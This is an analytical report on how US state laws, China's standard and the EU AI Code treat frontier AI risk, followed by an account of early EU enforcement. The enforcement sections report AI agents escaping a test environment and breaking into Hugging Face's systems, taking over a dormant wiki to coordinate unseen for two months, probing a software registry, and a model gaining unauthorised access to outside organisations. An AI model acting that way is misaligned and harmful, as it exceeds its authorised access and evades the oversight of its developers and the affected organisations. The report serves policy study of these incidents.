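Outside the EU, laws refer to standards for AI risk in three main ways. California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI companies to publish how they take account of standards. Texas offers a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework, as Colorado did in its original AI law. China has a national standard with numerical pass marks for services such as chatbots.

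### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

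Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition is narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk. It excludes manipulation of a whole population, and it might also exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal gang closely directs the model.

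The framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten subjects, including safeguards, security, the use of outside assessors and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The first subject listed is standards, and the company must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 doesn't name any standard or set a minimum, and a company that rejects a standard doesn't have to explain why.

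A company could therefore describe its approach by writing that its safety team reviews new standards every year and adopts those it finds suitable, even if the team has never changed a test because of a standard. The other nine subjects are harder to cover in one sentence, but the company still chooses its own thresholds and tests.

Following a standard brings no legal advantage under SB 53. The law instead requires a company to follow its own framework, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

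This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer breaks its framework if it commits to eight weeks of outside testing and stops after six, but a breach is much harder to show if it commits only to "appropriate" testing. Publication creates some pressure to promise more, because researchers and customers can compare frameworks. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. I don't expect the penalty to determine how much companies promise, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it applies to.

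New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is almost the same. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same ten subjects. The state could use this wording to argue against a framework that devotes one vague sentence to standards. Repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million each.

New York also has more room to tighten its rules. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make regulations (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office may consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask companies to present test results in a common format. California's legislature declared in SB 53 that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but it gave no state body a similar general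 power to prescribe what a framework contains.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois copied most of this scheme in July 2026 and added an audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

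California and New York both considered requiring audits. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing field time to grow. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

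The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Section 10 also requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor checks the company against commitments it wrote itself. The act requires auditors to use generally accepted auditing standards, which cover how to conduct an audit, but it names no outside standard for how to test a model or how safe the model must be.

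Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing each new model with 200 multiple-choice questions about virology and withholding any model that gets more than 95% right. If a model gets 91% and the company releases it, the auditor would have to report that the company kept this commitment, even if every expert thought such a test was a poor guide to whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. If the company had skipped the test, the auditor would have to report a material deviation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

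This kind of audit can detect whether a company has broken its commitments, but it doesn't test whether those commitments are strong enough. It is still useful because readers of a published framework would otherwise have to trust the company's claim that it ran the tests at all. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act, and other materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

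The audit comes closest to examining substance in its "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including how the company appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the act does not define internal controls. An auditor could therefore ask whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release and what happened next, or could just read the job description and confirm that the position is filled.

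The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but a company that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year. The company may have few candidates to choose from. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the act requires.

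The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for them to see the unredacted report. By contrast, signatories of the EU's Code must give the AI Office an unredacted Framework.

*Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Representative Trahan, describes a proposed US federal law under which the government would license verification organisations and the very largest developers would have to hire one. The verifier would assess whether a company's framework, governance and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This would be harder than checking whether the company did what it promised, and a verifier could reject a virology quiz as inadequate even if the company had run it exactly as planned. No existing standard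 defines an acceptable level, so somebody would first have to decide on one.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. In American AI laws, the condition is often that the company follows the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework has four functions: govern (setting up responsibilities and policies), map (working out where the system could cause harm), measure (assessing those risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them).

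In 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile to its AI Risk Management Framework, covering systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists 12 kinds of risk, from information about weapons to confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests actions for managing them. Neither document sets a minimum level of compliance, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so it is hard to say when a company has failed to follow them.

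The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* uses the Profile in this way. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* records that the act has been in force since 1 January 2026. The act bans a few practices, and most of the bans depend on what the company intended. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

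A company that breaks one of these bans has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. Feedback from other people and the company's own testing, including red-teaming, are among the other ways of discovering a violation that qualify, and neither requires the company to follow a framework.

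The defence rewards companies for looking for problems, which a rule that rewarded only paperwork would not do. It fits oddly with bans based on intent, though. A company can easily discover by testing that its chatbot encourages self-harm, but the act forbids this only if the company intended it, and companies usually know their own intentions without red-teaming. The defence would make more sense for a large company whose managers discovered what one team had been doing.

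The defence requires the company to discover the violation but doesn't mention fixing it. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation through testing and continued it, which lawmakers probably did not intend. The Attorney General must give a company 60 days' notice before suing and can't sue if the company cures the violation in that time and documents what it did. The defence therefore matters mainly to companies that don't meet those conditions.

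Texas's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, but the act doesn't require anyone to assess such a model before releasing it. The act also protects a company when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way. Much of the risk from general-purpose models comes from this kind of misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan an attack. A provider could therefore comply with the act without testing for dangerous capabilities, and never need its safe harbour.

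For a company that wants the defence based on internal review, the cheapest preparation is a table that matches its existing policies to NIST's headings. The act doesn't define "substantial compliance", so it is uncertain whether such a table would count. The penalties are small for a large provider, at $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

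Colorado's law, as first enacted in 2024, relied more heavily on standards. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. A company using such a system had to run a risk-management programme, and the law used NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as one measure of whether the programme was reasonable.

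Colorado's original text also contained a defence, with stricter conditions than Texas's. The company had to discover the violation through feedback, testing or internal review, cure it, and otherwise comply with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. It also had to prove that it met these conditions. A company that tested well but followed no framework could have used the defence in Texas but not in Colorado.

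The legal status of Colorado's safe harbour was never settled. The act was due to apply from February 2026, but in August 2025 lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026 while they argued about its content. Even the original version would have applied to general-purpose models only to a limited extent. A bank that used one to screen loan applicants would have come under the law. The provider might have had to supply information about the model, but would not have had to assess whether it could help someone make a weapon.

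Both states gave legal effect to frameworks written as advice. NIST could be vague about how much risk is tolerable because it was writing for organisations that wanted help. That vagueness becomes a problem when a court has to decide whether a company has followed the advice closely enough to avoid a penalty.

### Pass marks in China

China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally voluntary, since "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard. But under rules from 2023, a service that could influence public opinion, such as a general-purpose chatbot, needs a security assessment and registration before it opens to the Chinese public. Meeting the standard is the obvious way to show that the service is ready, although it does not guarantee registration.

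The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. They cover content that violates "core socialist values" (including subversion, separatism and terrorism), discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider builds banks of test questions about these risks, tests the model on a sample and counts the acceptable answers. The main figures come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024.

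| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the service refuse what it should refuse? | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test is a sensible precaution, because without it a service could pass the other two by refusing almost everything.

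The first bank must contain at least 50 questions on each risk in the groups on socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 on every other risk. The bank of questions to refuse must contain at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in those two groups.

These averages can hide failures on a single subject. In a hypothetical case, a service behaves well on almost every subject but gives usable instructions whenever a user asks for help with a terrorist attack. The provider has put the minimum number of questions on terrorism into each bank and draws its samples at random.

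Fifty of the 2,000 questions in the first bank are about terrorism, so a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The service fails all 25. If it also gives 35 bad answers on other subjects, it has 60 failures in 1,000 and passes with 94%.

In the second bank, 20 of the 500 questions are about terrorism, or about 12 in a sample of 300. The service wrongly answers all 12 and correctly refuses the other 288. Its refusal rate is 96%, so it has now met both pass marks despite answering every terrorism question in the sample.

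The example works because the pass marks apply to the whole sample and every failure counts equally, so a recipe for a bomb counts against the provider no more than a rude generalisation about people from another province.

This service would fail if each severe risk had its own pass mark, but the samples are too small to show that failures are rare. A service that refused all 12 questions on terrorism could still have a true failure rate above 20%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at the same level that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the provider would need to ask about 3,000 questions on terrorism alone and see no failures. Those questions would also have to resemble what determined attackers would ask, which is harder to achieve than a large sample.

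The provider writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones or train the service on them. The standard also focuses on the content of answers, so this kind of test would hardly measure a model's ability to break into a computer network or resist being shut down.

China's standard has an advantage over the American laws because providers don't set their own pass mark. A service that scores 89% fails, even if its provider considers the result acceptable. Under California's law, a provider that disliked a result could revise its framework and publish a justification within 30 days.

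### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with the EU's, under which a provider can rely on the Code, alternative adequate means or, in future, a harmonised standard.

| Design | What the provider must do | What it gains | An easy way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (California, New York, Illinois) | Publish a framework and follow it; in Illinois, also hire an auditor | No legal credit for following a standard | Promise little and keep the promise |
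| Safe harbour (Texas, Colorado's original law) | Follow a recognised framework if it wants that defence | A defence against penalties | Match existing policies to the framework's headings |
| Pass marks (China) | Build question banks and reach minimum scores | Evidence for registration | Write easy questions |
| Code or standard (EU) | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Recognised evidence from the Code; a presumption of conformity from a cited standard | Choose generous risk tiers and safety margins |

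The EU has the most demanding requirements for how providers assess severe risks. The Code has rules on how much effort testers must make and who they must be. The American laws leave these matters to each company, and China's standard mostly relies on counting instead. But the EU and the three American states share the weakness of letting the company itself decide how much risk is too much. China's standard sets the limit for the risks it measures, but that limit makes little sense for the worst risks.

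### Could one assessment serve several laws?

A provider could use one set of tests for the EU and the three American disclosure laws if it designed the tests for the strictest of them. The risks listed in the Code from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control cover most of what the states call catastrophic risk. For example, a provider that had tested its model thoroughly for help with biological weapons could describe the results in full to the AI Office, publish a summary in California and New York, and show the records to its auditor in Illinois.

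Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes for California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from its audit requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no explicit limit of that kind. This difference will rarely matter for a model sold across the United States.

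The reports and deadlines would still differ. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, while the Code's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. All three states also require large developers to send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Code requires a full assessment only by the time a model is released, so a provider that followed only the Code's timetable might have little to put in those summaries.

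The laws don't cover all the same models either. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below the American one. Its provider would have to assess systemic risk under EU law, but wouldn't need a framework for that model under California law.

Chinese registration would need separate work. A provider could reuse some questions about terrorism or discrimination, but it would have to write new ones about Chinese politics. Its evidence on hacking or loss of control would be of little use.

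Using the same evidence for several laws does not mean that complying with one counts as complying with another. California and New York let officials accept a federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting requirements. Illinois can accept one in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that one of Congress's draft bills, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, closely tracks the three state laws. The state provisions do not cover foreign rules, so none of the three states can accept the EU's Code as a substitute.

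However, a company could make the Code binding on itself under American law. If it wrote in its published framework that it follows the Safety and Security chapter, it would have to do so in all three states. A breach of the chapter could then lead to a penalty in California, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois would have to check for breaches. The company could better explain which best practices it incorporates, but its lawyers might well advise it to write only that its approach is "informed by" the Code.

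## How have providers and the AI Office used the code so far?

By late November 2026, the AI Office had used its new powers to demand information from model providers but had apparently not fined anyone. Signatories have publicly described their safety frameworks, but they share most of the reasoning behind their release decisions only with the AI Office. The incident-reporting rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

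### Talks before enforcement

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they could improve their assessment of systemic risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice". The Commission reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient, and expects the dialogues to intensify now that those powers exist.

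Dialogue suits the code, which so often asks for what is "appropriate". The AI Office can tell a company that its safety margin looks thin while there is still time to run more tests, whereas a fine would come long after release. But the talks leave no public record, so outsiders can't tell whether a company improved a weak test or persuaded the AI Office to accept it.

The signatory taskforce does similar work with all the signatories together. Its March 2026 meeting covered harmful manipulation and forecasts of risk tiers.

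Forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier are hard to compare, because each company defines its own tiers. One company might forecast a model that "helps novices" by the middle of next year, and another might put a 30% chance on a model that "helps trained biologists" by December. The AI Office could not combine those forecasts into an estimate of when the danger will arrive. A shared format would help, even if the companies still disagreed about the dates.

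Harmful manipulation is difficult to assess for another reason. Measuring whether a model could shift the beliefs of a whole population is much harder than checking whether it found a software flaw, and an experiment at that scale would be unethical.

### What three signatories' frameworks contain

Just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, as Daws (2026) reported on 31 July in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's description of its own governance lists testing before release, system cards (documents that report a new model's test results), a network of outside red-teamers and a public specification of how its models should behave. A company could do all of these and still not know how likely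 its model is to cause a disaster.

The companies' safety frameworks are more informative, because they state which results would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had public frameworks by the end of the Code's first few months. The table compares the 2025 versions, which show where the three companies started.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google (September 2025) |
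|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Tiers for biological and chemical weapons | Tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyber offence | Tiers | Under investigation, no formal tier | A tier |
| Harmful manipulation | No tier | No tier | A tier |
| Probability of harm | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Independent evaluation | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, where available and feasible | Input from outside experts, and a roughly yearly outside review of procedure | Possible, but not a fixed condition for release |

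All three also had tiers for a model's ability to speed up AI research. This ability is relevant to loss of control because a model that improves other models could make them harder to supervise.

The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, but those set by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are only partly so. OpenAI's "High" tier for biological weapons applies to a model that gives meaningful help to people with basic training in making a known threat. If such people completed 20% of the steps in a laboratory exercise without the model and 35% with it, the framework wouldn't establish whether that 15-point difference was "meaningful", and OpenAI would have to decide after seeing the result. Anthropic and Google also described their tiers in words and left the pass marks to separate evaluations. This makes it easier to replace an obsolete test, but it also gives providers more room to reinterpret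 an awkward result.

**Risk estimates.** None of the frameworks states how likely a harm is or how likely it would have to be before the company held a model back. OpenAI comes closest on severity, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This does not breach the Code, under which estimates belong in the Model Report and need not be numerical. But readers can't work out from the frameworks how much risk any of the three companies accepts.

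The 2025 frameworks were furthest from the Code on independent evaluation, which the Code requires by default. OpenAI decided for itself whether to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's yearly review checked whether the company had followed its own procedures, which it could have done fully while using poor tests. The next major version of Anthropic's framework, in February 2026, moved closer to the Code by introducing regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

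Manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so the missing tiers are awkward. Three months before the Commission published the Code, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. These gaps help explain why the taskforce needed to discuss manipulation. They don't prove a breach, because a signatory can give the AI Office a fuller framework than the one on its website, and the Commission treated signatories leniently until August 2026.

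Companies publish many test scores in system cards, but the public generally can't see the full Model Reports, safety margins, forecasts or unredacted frameworks. An outsider may therefore learn that a model scored 60% on a hacking test but not what score would have stopped its release. Knowing that threshold would be the best way to tell a substantive assessment from a formality.

### Meta's alternative means

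Meta refused to sign the Code, and little is publicly known about how it intends to show that it complies with the Act. The Act doesn't require Meta to publish the explanation it gives the Commission.

Meta could start with its Frontier AI Framework, first published in February 2025. The framework commits Meta to stop developing a model whose risk it considers critical and can't reduce. The first version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not harmful manipulation or loss of control. If Meta relied on that version alone, the Commission could reasonably ask how Meta assesses the other systemic risks that Article 55 covers.

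The AI Office seems to use the Code to assess even companies that have not signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". If Mätzler's wording reflects how officials think, a company gains less freedom by refusing to sign than the Act appears to offer.

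### Turning Commitment 8 into a checklist

Under Commitment 8, signatories agree to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, give the people responsible adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret the commitment, with priorities for each of these three measures and a detailed checklist for the first.

The report starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the clause. It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means a duty should not demand more than its aim requires, which could matter to a small developer without a board committee. *Effet utile* means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect. A company that appoints a chief risk officer but doesn't let that person see test results has arguably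 complied with the wording, but this principle gives the AI Office a reason to reject the arrangement. The report then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations based on both the legal interpretation and the comparison.

The table shows how a clause of this kind can become a list of questions, with one invented question for each of the four responsibilities in the Code.

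| Responsibility | A question with a yes or no answer | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Does a board committee receive regular reports on systemic risk? | Whether it has ever rejected a release plan |
| Ownership | Does each systemic risk have a named executive? | Whether that executive would delay a product |
| Support and monitoring | Is the chief risk officer independent of research and product teams? | Whether bad results reach that officer before the release date |
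| Assurance | Has internal audit examined the arrangement this year? | Whether the auditors understood the tests |

A checklist makes a clause as broad as Commitment 8 much more useful. It exposes gaps, such as a risk that two executives each thought the other was responsible for. The AI Office can use it to ask every company the same questions, and a chief risk officer can cite it when asking for more staff. After an incident, investigators can use it to find out quickly who should have acted.

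A checklist can show only that the positions exist and that someone holds them. To find out whether the arrangement works, the AI Office would need records of decisions, such as the minutes of a meeting at which the risk officer objected to a launch. The report covers the allocation of responsibility in more depth than resources or culture. Those two are harder to turn into yes or no questions, but they may have more effect on whether the named people can stop anything. Resources would be the easier of the two to cover in more depth, since Measure 8.2 covers money, staff, information and computing power, and a company can count at least some of these.

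### The Hugging Face break-in

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had signed the whole Code, so the break-in tested whether its commitment on serious incidents would get information to the regulator quickly.

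Under the Code, OpenAI had five days to report the breach once it reasonably suspected its models were involved. The Commission had published a reporting template in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the public timeline. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. If OpenAI first suspected its models when it read Hugging Face's announcement, its five-day reporting deadline fell on 21 July, the day it went public. If its engineers noticed earlier, the deadline was earlier too.

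OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the article does not say when. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the deadline without knowing that date and the date on which it first suspected its models.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. 高 reports that Benifei called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If Benifei is right, the AI Office found out on 21 July at the earliest, when the public did. Benifei may instead have been unaware of a confidential report. Either way, part of the complaint is about the Code, because a signatory that reports on the fifth day complies with it, even if the public hears the news first.

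Even if OpenAI reported late, the Commission had no power to fine it at the time.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI said that an internal research model it had never released was mainly responsible for the break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A company could therefore argue that it had no duty to report.

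One answer to this argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out in its account of the debate among lawmakers and lawyers. An agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world. But OpenAI had planned a contained test, and it is unclear whether a containment failure turns such a test into a real-world one. A court that considered the Act's purpose would probably decide that it does, since otherwise the exemption would cover the worst testing accidents.

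Arnold and Llerena say the agents ran on a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model. If a model on the EU market contributed to the break-in, its provider had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

That conclusion should worry the AI Office. Companies usually test their most capable models internally before release, so the next serious escape could easily involve only an unreleased model. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks during development, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to ignore that period. Still, a reporting duty that depends on which of two models did most of the hacking is a poor basis for early warning. Lawmakers could settle the matter by extending the duty to any model a company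 operates above the computing threshold, released or not.

### Incidents that outsiders found

Two other cases suggest that OpenAI read the duty narrowly. In spring 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to message one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts. In May, agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

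| Incident | Who made it public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, date unknown |
| German wiki, spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Outside researchers, in September | No formal report by 18 September |

News reports contradict each other on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report about it but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. The Commission could clear this up by publishing a dated list of the incident reports it receives, leaving out confidential details.

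Regnier also said that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they intend to take. This demand is sensible because the AI Office can learn much more from a company's account of what it will change than from a statement that an incident happened.

The Code's reporting deadlines fit these cases badly because each one depends on a defined harm. The wiki takeover caused no measurable damage, so OpenAI could argue that no deadline applied. But it provided evidence about loss of control at least as valuable as that from many damaging incidents, because agents coordinated for two months without anyone at the company stopping them. The Code treats near misses as possible grounds for reassessing a model, so OpenAI could have been required to reassess the risk even if it did not have to report the incident.

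A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Outside researchers found the wiki takeover, which existing monitoring had missed. A regulator that relies on providers to report will receive the fewest reports from the companies that monitor their models least, and those companies may appear to be the safest.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI. In September 2026, the company disclosed further cases of misaligned behaviour and announced an internal framework meant to speed up reporting. The timing suggests that public exposure influenced this change more than the Code did, since the Code had contained the reporting commitment for over a year.

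### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler considers their title, "Simple request for information", misleading. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The AI Office asked companies how they protect their models against theft by people or AI, how much access they give to external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright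 rules. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published their summary of training content or had not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions. Some of the most advanced developers received them, but others did not because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with those companies. A request may therefore only mean that the AI Office knew less about a company, and is not a sign that it suspects a breach. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

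The safety questions closely follow the Code's commitments on security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. They are good questions. The best is the one about outside recommendations, because a company that has never changed a decision after an external warning will find it hard to answer well. Virkkunen's summary doesn't mention risk tiers, safety margins or estimates of probability, although the full questionnaires may cover them. The Code gives companies the most freedom on these points, and the AI Office would learn most about the quality of an assessment by questioning companies closely about them.

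### From questions to threats

The Commission's tone hardened in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, even though part of the legal argument depends on that.

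Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's requests to them concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a summary of the story in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. These subjects match the August questions, so she may have been describing the same requests. The October reports are therefore weak evidence of a second round.

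The Commission asked for more information in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

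These later questions come closer to testing the substance of a risk assessment. If a company's agents have escaped from a test but its estimate of the risk from loss of control hasn't changed, the company needs a convincing explanation. It might have already allowed for such escapes in its estimate, or it might not have connected the incident with its assessment.

None of this is a finding that either company broke the law. In late November, Uuk still described the Commission as gathering information, and campaigners were urging it to move on to evaluations and fines. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in these cases, which gives the Commission a reason to prepare carefully before imposing a fine that a court might cancel.

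### Complaints, whistleblowers and scientific advice

The AI Office opened three channels for information when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
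| Whistleblower tool | People who work with providers | Possible violations by providers of systems or models |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | The model provider's duties |

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that the channel covers Articles 53 to 55, so a downstream provider can complain about a poor risk assessment as well as missing documentation. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that two of the three channels require complainants to give their names, and that the AI Office keeps case files for ten years after closing them.

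The whistleblower tool could matter most for risk assessment, because employees may know things that would not normally appear in a Model Report. For example, an employee may know that a team shortened a test to meet a launch date, or that managers set the safety margin after seeing the results.

Outside researchers found two of OpenAI's incidents, but they have a less obvious way to report to the AI Office, because they don't work for the provider and many don't build products on its models. The general complaint tool is for AI systems, so a researcher with evidence about a model's systemic risk might have to frame it as a complaint about a product such as ChatGPT. Researchers can also write to the AI Office directly, but a dedicated channel would make such reports easier to track.

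The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. Abate will support its work on testing and evaluating models. The Commission's 60-member scientific panel had recently held its first meeting.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. If 5 to 15 companies have to follow the Safety and Security chapter, as its drafters assumed, the unit has roughly two to seven people per company. A team of that size can read every Model Report closely, but it could not repeat many of the tests without outside help. By early October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

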